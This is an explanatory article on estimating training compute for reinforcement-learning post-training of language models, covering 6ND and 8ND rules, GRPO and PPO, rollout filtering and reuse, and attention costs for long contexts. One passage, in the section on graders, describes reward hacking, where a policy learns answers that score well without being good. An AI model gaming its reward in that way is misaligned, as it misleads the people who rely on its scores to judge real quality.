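# Measuring compute in reinforcement learning and reasoning-model post-training

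## What does an RL training run do, and how is training compute normally counted?

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to produce an AI model. Researchers measure it because it is a strong predictor of how good the model will be. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained language models of many sizes and found that prediction error fell smoothly as they added parameters, text and compute. Some of these trends spanned more than seven orders of magnitude. The paper also gave a short formula for estimating the compute of a training run, which later work adopted.

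The formula fits pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a very large text collection. All later training is post-training, and for years it used so little compute that analysts could leave it out of their estimates. Since late 2024 developers have added a compute-heavy stage of reinforcement learning (RL). The model writes attempts at tasks, other programs grade them, and the training software adjusts the model to make better attempts more likely. Much of this work has no counterpart in pretraining, so the formula omits or miscounts it.

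### Counting the compute of pretraining

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters, or weights, are billions of adjustable numbers arranged in layers. A forward pass runs tokens through all the layers to predict the next token. In training, a backward pass follows. The software compares the prediction with the actual next token, then works back through the layers to find how a small change in each weight would have changed the error. The result is the gradient, which the software uses to adjust every weight slightly to lower the error.

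Training compute is normally counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Almost all the arithmetic in a forward pass is matrix multiplication, in which each weight is multiplied by an incoming number and the product is added to a running sum. The multiplication and the addition are 1 FLOP each, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP to process one token.

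The backward pass costs twice as much, because each layer has two products to compute instead of one. The first is the gradient for the layer's own weights. The second is the gradient for the layer's inputs, without which the calculation could not continue into the layer before. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook, works through both and shows that each takes as many operations as the forward multiplication did. So the backward pass comes to about 4N FLOP per token, the two passes together to 6N, and a run over D tokens to

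C ≈ 6ND

where C is the training compute in FLOP. The rule leaves some things out. The largest omission is attention, the operation by which each token draws on the tokens before it, and whose cost per token grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues could drop it because their models read only 1,024 tokens at a time. In a typical large model, by the estimate in How To Scale Your Model, attention overtakes the rest of the arithmetic only at around 64,000 tokens.

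Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer holds many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a routing component sends each token through only a few of them. The unused experts add no arithmetic for that token, so N must count only the active parameters, meaning those used for any one token.

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in December 2024, makes a convenient worked example. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The estimate is

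6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Anyone who put in the total parameter count by mistake would get a figure 18 times too high.

DeepSeek's own figures provide a check on the rule. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that training the model took about 250 billion FLOP per token for texts of 4,096 tokens, while the rule gives 222 billion. At the reported figure, pretraining comes to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For a conventional model with 72 billion parameters, the paper lists 394 billion FLOP per token, and the rule gives 432 billion. The rule therefore seems likely to be within about a tenth of the true figure in either direction, which is close enough for comparing models whose compute differs by factors of ten.

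Notation causes larger errors than that. Zhao and colleagues' table gives these numbers in "GFLOPS", which elsewhere usually means billions of operations *per second*, a speed rather than an amount. Epoch AI also warns in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* that some authors and measuring tools count a multiplication and its accompanying addition as one operation, which halves the total.

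The same guide, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, describes a second method for cases where the model's details are secret or too complicated. It starts from GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one accelerator chip reserved for one hour, whether or not the chip is busy. To estimate the number of operations, one multiplies the GPU-hours by each chip's peak speed and by the utilisation, which is the useful FLOP performed as a fraction of what the chips could have performed in that time. Utilisation is always well below one, because chips wait for data from memory and from each other. Epoch AI recommended assuming 0.3 for large language models, based on evidence mostly from the early 2020s.

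For DeepSeek-V3, both numbers are public. Pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, and dividing 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by that time gives about 340 trillion operations per second per chip. Converting this speed into a utilisation requires choosing which peak speed to compare it with, because a chip's peak depends on the number format and DeepSeek mixed 8-bit arithmetic with more precise formats.

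### One step of reinforcement learning

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People or other models supply prompts and good answers, and the model trains to reproduce the answers token by token. SFT uses compute in the same way as pretraining, but on a smaller scale. The text already exists, and each token goes through a forward and a backward pass each time the model trains on it, so 6ND applies.

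RL starts with only tasks, and the model has to produce the attempts itself. The model being trained is usually called the policy. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the prompt to the final answer, including any tool use. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as a loop of generation, assessment and training.

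The most common algorithm in published work on reasoning models is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The training step below uses the settings that *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports for R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from the V3 base model by RL alone, without SFT.

1. The training software draws a batch of prompts. R1-Zero's batches held 32 questions.
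2. Copies of the policy write a group of rollouts for each prompt. R1-Zero wrote 16 per question, 512 in all, with a ceiling of 32,768 tokens per rollout that rose to 65,536 late in the run. This is decoding: new tokens come one at a time, and there is no backward pass.
3. A grader scores every rollout. R1-Zero's grader was a set of rules that matched a mathematical answer against the known one, or compiled a program and ran it on test cases. A further rule rewarded the required format.
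4. The software converts the scores, or rewards, into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each rollout did than the others in its group.
5. The gradient update follows. The policy makes a forward and a backward pass over the rollouts, and the software changes the weights so that tokens from rollouts with positive advantages become more likely and the others less so.
6. The new weights go to the copies that generate, and the next step begins.

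The fourth step gives GRPO its name. A rollout's advantage is its reward minus its group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 rollouts are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the other 12 earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct rollout then has an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, whether or not it helped reach the answer. If all 16 rollouts succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal, although generating it took just as much compute.

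The update includes two safeguards against changing the policy too much. A clipping rule limits how much the training objective can improve by moving a token's probability far from its value when the rollout was generated. A penalty discourages drift from a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the policy. DeepSeek replaced this copy with the latest policy every 400 steps.

Real systems do not always follow the six steps strictly in order. To save time, DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at once and split them into 16 batches, with one update per batch. This implies that the generators received new weights only once every 16 updates. A "step" in a training report may therefore mean one update or one full cycle. For R1-Zero it means one update, and training used about 5.3 million rollouts over 10,400 steps.

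Before GRPO, the standard algorithm was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). The two differ mainly in how they compute the advantage. PPO trains a second network alongside the policy, called the value model or critic, to predict the reward from a partial answer. Comparing these predictions with the results gives a separate advantage for each token. This feedback is finer than GRPO's, but the value model is typically about as large as the policy and needs its own forward and backward passes. Besta and colleagues estimate that it doubles the compute of the training stage. It also takes up memory. In *Lecture 4* of a course on post-training, Nathan Lambert lists four models that PPO keeps loaded, whose weights alone fill about 56 gigabytes for a policy of 7 billion parameters.

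| Model | State | Work in each step | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Trained | Writes rollouts; forward and backward passes in the update | Yes | Yes |
| Value model | Trained | Predicts rewards; forward and backward passes in the update | Yes | No |
| Reference model | Frozen | Forward pass over finished rollouts | Usually | Optional |
| Reward model | Frozen | Forward pass to score finished rollouts | If the grader is a trained model | If the grader is a trained model |

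GRPO calculates a rollout's advantage by comparing it only with other rollouts for the same prompt, so it often needs many more samples per prompt, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. Some of the compute saved by not training a value model therefore goes into generating more answers. The case against the value model is stronger for long chains of reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that the final reward is very hard to predict from a partial answer when the model keeps revising its work. In DeepSeek's comparison on mathematics problems, PPO came close to GRPO only after careful tuning, and the tuning runs also use compute.

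### From human feedback to checkable answers

The choice of RL algorithm does not determine how rollouts are graded. In RL from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, developers train a reward model to predict which one people prefer, and that model then scores the rollouts. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) set the pattern of SFT, then reward-model training, then PPO. In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the result, for instance by matching a number or running unit tests. The first GRPO experiments used a reward model, and Wolfe, in *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs*, calls it a common misconception that GRPO did away with one.

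The choice of grader affects how long a run can usefully last. A reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy trained against it for long enough learns to produce answers that score well without being good, which is called reward hacking. DeepSeek gave this as a reason for not using trained reward models in R1-Zero. In the second RL stage of R1, the released model, DeepSeek used preference rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps. A program that checks answers is harder to exploit, but it works only where an answer can be right or wrong.

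RLHF stayed small compared with pretraining. All of DeepSeek-V3's post-training, including SFT, took 5,000 of the run's 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about 0.2%. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1's results on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, kept improving both with more RL and with more time to think about each question, but it did not disclose how much compute either used. DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025 with a published recipe. R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during its RL run. According to a figure Wolfe quotes, the run used about 100,000 GPU-hours, 20 times as many as all of V3's post-training.

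According to *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026), large-scale RL then became the main part of post-training. By 2026 the recipes had changed again. Developers now often train many specialist models, each with its own SFT and RL, and distil them into a single model. This model learns from the scores the specialists give its own output.

### What a compute figure depends on

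A single compute figure for an RL run depends on three choices, and often only one of them is reported. The first is the unit. FLOP measure arithmetic, GPU-hours measure how long machines are occupied, and converting between them requires a utilisation figure. Pretraining keeps chips busy at a fairly steady rate, so the conversion is fairly reliable. RL alternates between very different kinds of work, so a utilisation figure from pretraining may be far off.

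The next choice is which parts of the run to include, and two accurate counts of the same run can differ severalfold because of it. A narrow count includes only the gradient update, the one part of an RL step that resembles pretraining. A wider count adds generating the rollouts, then the passes through the reward, reference and value models, and perhaps the work of the CPUs that run the tests.

The last choice is which training stages to count. The 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP calculated above for DeepSeek-V3 covers only pretraining. DeepSeek's total of 2.788 million GPU-hours also includes post-training and 119,000 GPU-hours spent training the model to handle longer texts, but it excludes earlier research and trial runs. The choice is harder for a model distilled from a dozen specialists, because each specialist had its own training run, and counting only the final run would leave out most of the RL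 that went into the model.

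## Why does the pretraining formula fail for reinforcement learning?

In pretraining, D clearly means the number of tokens the model trains on. In an RL run, it could mean the tokens in the prompts (the only text the developer supplies), the tokens the policy generates, or the tokens the gradient updates train on. The number trained on may be smaller than the number generated, because the software discards some rollouts, or larger, because it trains on some of them repeatedly.

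A policy with 30 billion active parameters might generate 16 rollouts for each of 256 prompts at every step, averaging 10,000 tokens each, for 1,000 steps. If the prompts average 200 tokens, the developer supplies about 51 million tokens over the run, and the policy generates about 41 billion. The rule 6ND gives 9.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for the prompts and 7.4 × 10²¹ for the generated tokens, 800 times as much. Even the larger figure is too low, because it omits the compute used to generate the tokens before training on them.

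### The cost of one generated token

To write a token, the policy makes one forward pass, which takes about 2N FLOP. The trainer, meaning the software that performs the gradient updates, then runs the finished rollout through the policy again, forward and backward, for 6N per token. It cannot skip the forward half of this work. The backward pass needs the intermediate results from every layer, and the generating software, which is usually a separate program, does not keep them. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, count RL this way, with 2ND for generation and 6ND for the update. The total is

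C ≈ 8ND

where D is the number of generated tokens.

Each step of the example produces 4,096 rollouts, or 41 million tokens. Generating these tokens takes 2 × (30 × 10⁹) × (41 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the update takes 7.4 × 10¹⁸. The total is 9.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per step and 9.8 × 10²¹ FLOP for the run.

Generation is only a quarter of the arithmetic in this simple case, but it usually takes most of the time, because chips sit idle during decoding while data loads from memory. Like 6ND, the 8ND rule omits the compute used for attention, which matters more in RL because rollouts can be very long.

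Epoch AI also used 8 FLOP per active parameter per token in its estimate for DeepSeek-R1, but calculated the figure differently. It counted 4 for the backward pass and 4 for decoding, because DeepSeek's attention design roughly doubles the arithmetic needed to generate a token at the lengths involved. Epoch left out the trainer's forward pass, which would raise the figure for R1 to about 10. For a model with attention that needs less compute, the same method would give 2 + 4 = 6, the pretraining figure.

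Some trainers run another forward pass because the clipping rule uses each token's probability at the time the policy generated it. The generation software can report this probability, but its values differ slightly from the trainer's because the two programs do the arithmetic differently. A trainer can avoid the mismatch by recomputing the old probabilities before the first update, which takes 2N FLOP per token. This raises the total to 10N per token, and the example run to 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. The extra pass is unnecessary if each rollout gets only one update and the weights have not changed since generation, because the update's own forward pass already provides these probabilities. Limozin and colleagues do not count an extra pass. When a paper does use 10N, the additional 2N is usually for a reference model.

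### Rollouts that the trainer throws away

The 8N rule holds only if every generated token goes through exactly one update. A more general formula is

C ≈ N × T × (2 + 6fr)

where T is the number of tokens generated, f is the fraction of them that the trainer keeps, and r is the number of times it trains on each one it keeps. The number of trained tokens, counting repeats, is T × f × r, so the cost per trained token is 6N + 2N/(fr). With f and r both equal to 1, this is 8N. If the trainer recomputes probabilities for the rollouts it keeps, the brackets gain another 2f.

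In GRPO, f often falls below 1 because some groups are uniform, meaning all their rollouts earn the same reward. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, a group of G rollouts is uniform with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. For G = 16, this probability is close to zero at p = 0.5, 19% at p = 0.9, and 85% at p = 0.99.

Real problem sets contain many such extremes. In *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (Koyluoglu, 2026), Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, attempted 37,970 mathematics problems eight times each before any RL. It got either every attempt right or every attempt wrong on 51.4% of them. Further training does not necessarily reduce the waste. *sGPO* (Sudalairaj, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model before and after one pass through a training set. The share of problems the model never solved in eight attempts fell from 37.6% to 29.6%, but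 the share it solved about three-quarters of the time or more rose from 9.1% to 34.4%.

The compute used on a uniform group depends on whether the trainer keeps it in the batch. If it does, each token goes through the full update and takes 8N FLOPs in total. The tokens provide no learning signal about the task, though they can still affect the weights through side terms such as the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Dropping the group before the update saves 6N FLOPs per token.

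If the trainer in the example drops 40% of the groups, generation still takes 2.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per step, but the update falls from 7.4 × 10¹⁸ to 4.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the whole run from 9.8 × 10²¹ to 6.9 × 10²¹. Compute per trained token nevertheless rises from 8N to 6N + 2N/0.6 ≈ 9.3N, because the same generation compute is spread over fewer trained tokens.

DAPO, an open-source variant of GRPO, uses dynamic sampling: it drops uniform groups and generates new ones until the batch is full. If 40% of groups are uniform, the policy must generate about 6,800 rollouts to collect 4,096 useful ones. Each trained token again takes 9.3N FLOP, but the run now takes 1.15 × 10²² FLOP. The same discard rate lowers total compute by 30% if the trainer doesn't replace the dropped groups and raises it by 17% if it does.

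Refilling also makes reported step counts misleading. According to *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), people who use dynamic sampling normally report learning steps, but there may be, for instance, five times as many sampling steps. At that ratio, each trained token in the example would take 16N FLOP, including 10N for generation, and the 1,000 reported steps would take 2.0 × 10²² FLOP, twice what the 8N rule gives.

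The same paper derives the expected number of answers for a version in which the policy keeps answering one problem until it has at least one success and one failure. That number is 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1, where p is the probability of success. It is 3 at p = 0.5, about 10 at p = 0.9 and about 100 at p = 0.99, so a few problems that the policy has nearly mastered can use up much of the sampling.

The fraction f should be measured in tokens, not groups, because discarded rollouts may be longer or shorter than the rest. Sudalairaj and colleagues found that harder problems led to longer answers. If the 40% of groups that the trainer drops averaged 15,000 tokens, and the average over all groups remained 10,000, only 40% of the tokens would reach the update and each trained token would require 11N FLOPs.

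Unfinished rollouts also need to be counted carefully. A rollout that hits the length limit without giving an answer has used as many tokens as any in the batch. The trainer may treat it as a failure and train on it, or leave it out, which lowers f. A system may also start more rollouts than it needs and stop the slowest once enough have finished. Tokens generated in the stopped rollouts still count toward T, even though they aren't used for training.

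Stopping generation early can also save compute. *Selective Rollout* (2026) describes a method that predicts partway through generation which groups will turn out uniform, and stops them. DAPO's filter, by contrast, acts only after the policy has written the whole group. In the example without refilling, stopping the unwanted 40% of groups halfway would reduce generation by a fifth. Since generation is the smaller part of the arithmetic, the whole run would save only about 7%.

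A trainer could save more by not starting those groups. Koyluoglu's method sorts problems by difficulty and learns during training which levels currently produce mixed results. DAPO generated 2.1 times as many rollouts as this method to reach the same accuracy. However, the comparison leaves out Koyluoglu's initial survey, which made eight attempts at every problem. The survey took about 304,000 rollouts, while the largest training run used only 32,000. A survey rollout needs no update, but if answers were of similar length, the survey still took about twice as much arithmetic as that run. Koyluoglu could reuse the survey across dozens of runs, but someone training a single model would use it only once. Sudalairaj and colleagues also survey the problems first, but they include the survey in their total. That total is 8.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, including 1.6 × 10¹⁸ for the survey, compared with 22.3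 × 10¹⁸ for DAPO.

### Rollouts that the trainer uses again

Reuse, by contrast, lowers the compute per trained token. If the trainer goes through each batch twice, the policy still generates the rollouts only once, so each trained token takes 7N FLOP on average. With more passes, the average approaches 6N, as in pretraining. Epoch AI's formula has the same structure, with 8 FLOP per parameter for the first use of a token and 6 for each later use.

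Training can involve several updates per batch without reusing any rollouts. R1-Zero made 16 updates per round of generation, each on different rollouts, so r was 1. Limozin and colleagues similarly generated rollouts for 128 prompts at a time and updated on 64 at a time. Finding r therefore requires knowing how often each rollout passes through the trainer.

The table applies the general formula to the example run.

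| Version of the example run | Tokens generated per step | Tokens trained on per step | FLOP for the run | Cost per trained token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every rollout used once | 41 million | 41 million | 9.8 × 10²¹ | 8N |
| Same, with probabilities recomputed | 41 million | 41 million | 1.2 × 10²² | 10N |
| 40% of groups dropped | 41 million | 25 million | 6.9 × 10²¹ | 9.3N |
| 40% dropped and replaced | 68 million | 41 million | 1.15 × 10²² | 9.3N |
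| Five sampling steps per learning step | 205 million | 41 million | 2.0 × 10²² | 16N |
| Two passes over every rollout | 41 million | 82 million | 1.7 × 10²² | 7N |

A trainer can also reuse rollouts across steps by storing them and mixing them into later batches. This method, called replay, raises the average r. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) compares replay with ordinary GRPO at equal learner FLOP, which count only the arithmetic of the updates. The paper calls this choice conservative because the replay method also generated fewer tokens. The comparison is therefore fair to ordinary GRPO, but learner FLOP don't measure a run's total compute because they exclude generating the rollouts.

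Some methods train on text that the policy did not generate. Limozin and colleagues calculated the compute of LUFFY, which trains on seven of the policy's own rollouts and one DeepSeek-R1 solution for each question. They counted 8N FLOP per token for the rollouts and 6N for the R1 solution, since the policy did not have to generate it. This leaves out the compute R1 used to generate the solutions. The dataset holds about 46,000 of them, averaging 4,200 tokens, and R1 has 37 billion active parameters, so generating them took about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. For comparison, Limozin and colleagues put their own short recipe, SFT on the same solutions followed by 50 steps of RL, at 3.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The omission does not affect their comparison with LUFFY, because both recipes use the same solutions, but it would affect a comparison with a run that used only the policy's own rollouts.

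Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, do count the compute used to collect old solutions. Their method starts the policy partway through a correct solution to a hard problem and has it finish the rest. To get each solution, they sampled from the starting model until one was correct. If that takes R attempts of D tokens each, it uses 2RND FLOPs. The starting model almost never solved these problems, even in 512 attempts. At 500 attempts per success, sampling would use 1,000N FLOPs per token of accepted solution, and generation would be nearly all of the arithmetic instead of a quarter.

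### How researchers define RL compute

Setlur and colleagues use the most adaptable published rule, which counts 2N FLOPs for each sampled token and 6N for each token in an update. Because they count sampled tokens and update tokens separately, the rule needs no assumption about how many rollouts the trainer discarded or reused. Other papers use simpler rules.

In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and calculated compute as 6N per processed token, which leaves out the compute used for generation. The omission has little effect on their main result, a trend line between compute and error on logarithmic scales. If the missing share is constant, including it shifts the line sideways without changing its slope. But anyone who compares a compute figure from the paper with one from a pretraining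 run will be using an RL figure that is a quarter too low.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) use 8N, or 10N with a reference model. They trained small models on chess to find how best to divide compute between pretraining and RL. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best RL fraction rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. If the 32% was calculated with 10N, counting only 6N for RL would reduce it to about 22%, with no change in the training.

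Sudalairaj and colleagues list the same three parts as Shen and colleagues, for a total of 10N, but use 12N as an upper bound to allow for overheads and inefficient software. Inefficient software mostly leaves chips idle and adds little arithmetic, so it belongs in the utilisation figure, not in a count of operations. Using 12N also slightly favours their method. They report a 2.5-fold saving over DAPO and expect a larger one if training took 8N. By their own figures, the saving would shrink to 2.3-fold, because training would take less compute while the initial survey would take the same amount.

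A relative overhead can mislead in the same way. *GradAlign* (2026) reports an overhead of about 65% for its data-selection method, which generates extra rollouts and computes extra gradients to decide which problems to train on. That percentage is relative to the update alone, at 6N per token. If the baseline also included generating the rollouts for the update, the overhead would be about 50%.

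Papers also differ in how they count prompt tokens. Limozin and colleagues count only the responses. Shen and colleagues count the prompt again for every rollout, which overstates the computation if the generating software processes each prompt once and shares the result across the group. For the example's 200-token prompts, the difference is 2%. It would be large for Setlur and colleagues, whose prompts sometimes include 12,000 to 14,000 tokens of an earlier solution. The trainer still has to process that text, even though it does not teach the policy to imitate it.

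The next table applies several of these definitions to the simplest version of the example run.

| Source | Rule | Tokens counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | 6N | All processed in training | 7.5 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| Limozin and colleagues | 8N | Responses | 9.8 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| Setlur and colleagues | 2N for sampling, 6N for updates | Prompts and responses | 1.0 × 10²² FLOP |
| Shen and colleagues, with a reference model | 10N | Prompts and responses | 1.25 × 10²² FLOP |
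| Sudalairaj and colleagues | 12N | Generated | 1.5 × 10²² FLOP |

The highest figure is twice the lowest, even though the run has no discarded or reused rollouts.

### Dividing a sampling budget

All these rules need a token count, which nobody has before the run starts, because answer lengths change during training. For planning, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, count rollouts instead. They define compute as

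C = problems per batch × rollouts per problem × steps

which makes the example a run of 256 × 16 × 1,000, or about 4.1 million rollouts. The definition covers only sampling. In their main experiments this was a reasonable shortcut, because the trainer did not filter out uniform groups, and the cost of updates rose in line with the number of tokens generated. With filtering, the shortcut would work less well. Larger groups are less often uniform, so more of their rollouts would go on to the expensive update.

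Cheng and colleagues studied how best to divide a fixed compute budget among the three factors. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on two sets of mathematics problems. Before training, the model solved the 6,000 easy problems between 30% and 60% of the time, and the 5,000 hard ones at most about 6% of the time. They varied the number of problems per batch from 32 to 1,024 and the rollouts per problem from 8 to 2,048, within a limit on total batch size. For each budget, they looked for the combination that scored best on held-out problems. Including checks on two other models, the experiments took about 120,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips.

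The best number of rollouts per problem (the group size) rose with the compute budget and then levelled off. Runs with small groups improved quickly but plateaued early, while runs with large groups improved slowly at first but kept improving for longer. On the easy set, with 32 problems per batch, the best group size levelled off at 512, and groups of up to 2,048 did no better. On the hard set, it levelled off at a smaller size. Cheng and colleagues suggest that very large groups use too much of the budget on problems the model still cannot solve, leaving fewer updates for those it has begun to solve.

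On the easy set, varying the number of problems per batch changed the score by only 1.9%, compared with 9.2% for rollouts per problem. On the hard set, the two effects were closer, at 2.2% and 3.1%. The paper recommends choosing the rollouts per problem to suit the compute budget, using the smallest number of problems per batch that keeps training stable, and using the remaining compute for more training steps.

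On easy problems, larger groups mainly made the model more reliable, so it more often got all four attempts right. On hard problems, they mainly increased the number of problems it could solve at least once in four attempts. Cheng and colleagues also found that learning some problems could make the model worse at others, and that larger groups made progress more even.

Two other studies, which measured compute in FLOP, support the general pattern. Tan and colleagues tried groups of 4 to 32 on 7-billion-parameter models and found that small groups were better at low budgets and large ones at high budgets. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that 5 rollouts per prompt gave better results than 64 for the same compute early in training, but 64 eventually matched or beat 5. The exact optimum is less general, because it can depend on the size of the training set. When Cheng and colleagues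 cut theirs from 6,000 problems to 500, the best group size levelled off at 256, and groups of 512 led to overfitting.

They also repeated their main analysis with generated tokens in place of rollouts. The best group size again rose and levelled off, but it rose less steeply because models trained with more compute tended to write longer answers. Rollouts are therefore a workable unit within one set of experiments, but not for comparing different runs. By the 8N rule, one 10,000-token rollout in the example takes 2.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to generate and train on, 43 times as much as a 1,000-token rollout from a 7-billion-parameter model.

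## How do long answers and many-turn tasks change the count?

The 10,000th token of an answer takes more arithmetic than the tenth, but the 8N rule counts every token the same because it leaves out attention. Tasks with tools complicate the count further, because most of the text in a rollout may come from the tools, and the software may process the same text many times.

### Attention in a long rollout

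At each layer, the model turns every token into three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To process a new token, the software compares its query with the keys of all earlier tokens, then uses the results as weights in adding up their values. In a standard transformer, each list has d entries, where d is the model's width, the number of values that represent one token between layers. With s earlier tokens, the comparisons take 2sd FLOP and the weighted sum another 2sd. The layer also has about 12d² weights, at 2 FLOP each. The ratio of attention to parameter FLOP is therefore

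4sd / 24d² = s / (6d)

The appendix of *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) derives the same ratio. Attention takes as much arithmetic as everything else combined when the sequence length s is six times the model's width d. For Meta's Llama 3 70B, which has a width of 8,192, that is about 49,000 tokens, close to Epoch AI's figure of around 50,000. *LongLoRA* (2023) profiled Llama 2 7B, which is half as wide, and found that attention took 24.5% of the FLOP at 8,192 tokens and 72.2% at 65,536, close to the 25.0% and 72.7% that the formula gives.

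The factor of 6 depends on the proportions of the layers. For the mixture-of-experts models in *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026), the crossover comes at 16 times the width. Small models are narrow, so they reach the crossover at shorter lengths. *Dynamic Short Convolutions Improve Transformers* (2026) adds an attention term to 6ND, and at only 4,096 tokens this term makes up 25% to 47% of the total. A study that compares models of many sizes by 6N alone, as Tan and colleagues did, therefore undercounts compute by a larger proportion for small models than for large ones. This could change the slope of a trend line as well as its height.

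The ratio s/(6d) holds for a token with s others before it. Averaged over a rollout of s tokens, the ratio is s/(12d), because the average token has half the text before it. Papers don't all apply this halving, so their attention figures can differ by a factor of two. *Context Parallelism for Scalable Million-Token Inference* (2024) applies it to Llama 3 405B reading a million tokens, and gets 4.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for attention against 8.1 × 10¹⁷ for the weights. The LongLoRA figures fit the formula without the halving, so they seem to include comparisons with later tokens, which the model doesn't use and efficient software skips. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) uses the full count for reading a text and the halved count for writing it.

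In the example run from the previous section, rollouts averaged 10,000 tokens. With standard attention and a model width of 6,000, attention adds 5,000/36,000, or 14%, so the 8N rule becomes about 9.1N. With rollouts of 100,000 tokens, it would become 19N. An exact count requires the length of each rollout, not just the average, because attention FLOP grow with the square of the length. For example, two rollouts of 2,000 and 18,000 tokens need 64% more attention FLOP than two of 10,000.

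DeepSeek-V3 departs much further from the formula. Its width of 7,168 would put the crossover at 43,000 tokens, but Epoch AI puts it near 5,000 for decoding. The difference comes from multi-head latent attention, which stores a compressed version of the keys and values. This saves memory but requires more arithmetic for every earlier token that a new one attends to.

Epoch AI estimates 4 FLOP per parameter for generation in DeepSeek-R1's RL. It assumes an average length of about 4,000 tokens, close enough to the crossover to treat attention and parameter FLOP as equal. The 4 may be a little high, because the average token of a 4,000-token answer has only 2,000 tokens before it, which would give about 2.8. But answer lengths varied, and the longest answers raise the average number of preceding tokens. Epoch AI left the backward pass at its usual 4 because the trainer has the whole rollout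 at once, which makes it practical to decompress the keys and values before using them.

### Models with cheaper attention

Many models from 2025 and 2026 use attention designs that reduce this growth. Linear attention replaces the growing store of keys and values with a summary of fixed size, so each new token takes the same amount of arithmetic however long the text is. In *MiniMax-01* (2025), the FLOP formula for linear attention has no term that grows faster than the number of tokens. But purely linear models were poor at retrieving details from earlier text, so MiniMax kept standard attention in every eighth layer. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, from July 2026, also mixes the two types. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes most of its layers as linear, and *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) gives the split as 69 linear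 layers and 24 full ones, so compute per token grows with length in only about a quarter of the layers.

Sparse attention keeps the store but reads only some of it. In SK Telecom's A.X K2, each token reads 2,048 positions, which *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) puts at 1.6% of the store for a 128,000-token text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) combines selection with compression. Some layers merge small groups of tokens into single entries and read only the most relevant ones. Others merge far more tokens into each entry and read every entry. According to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), the smaller version, V4-Flash, has 21 layers of the first kind, which pick 512 entries, and 20 of the second, in which each entry covers 128 tokens. Compute still grows with context length, because a component called the indexer scans the whole context to choose what to read.

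DeepSeek reports that at a context of one million tokens, V4-Pro uses 27% as many FLOP per token as its predecessor, V3.2, despite having more active parameters. For a later model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that lengthening the context from 4,000 to one million tokens raises the FLOP for generating a token by only a quarter. Both figures weight operations by number format. In the V4.1-Flash comparison, an 8-bit operation counts as half a 16-bit one, and a 4-bit operation as a quarter. Moving part of the attention computation to a smaller format therefore lowers the reported FLOP even if the number of operations stays the same. This means the figures aren't directly comparable with plain operation counts.

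The 8N rule may be nearly right for an RL run on one of these models, even with very long sequences, but it can be off by more than half for a model with standard attention. Estimating the compute therefore requires knowing the architecture as well as N and the token count.

### Tasks with many turns

When a model uses tools, it writes a command, the software runs it, and the output joins the context for the next turn. The model processes this output by prefill, which handles the tokens in parallel and takes about 2N FLOP per token, the same as writing one.

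In a many-turn task, a model can cache the keys and values of tokens it has already processed, so that each turn needs a forward pass only for the new tokens. Without this cache, the model has to process the entire context again at the start of each turn.

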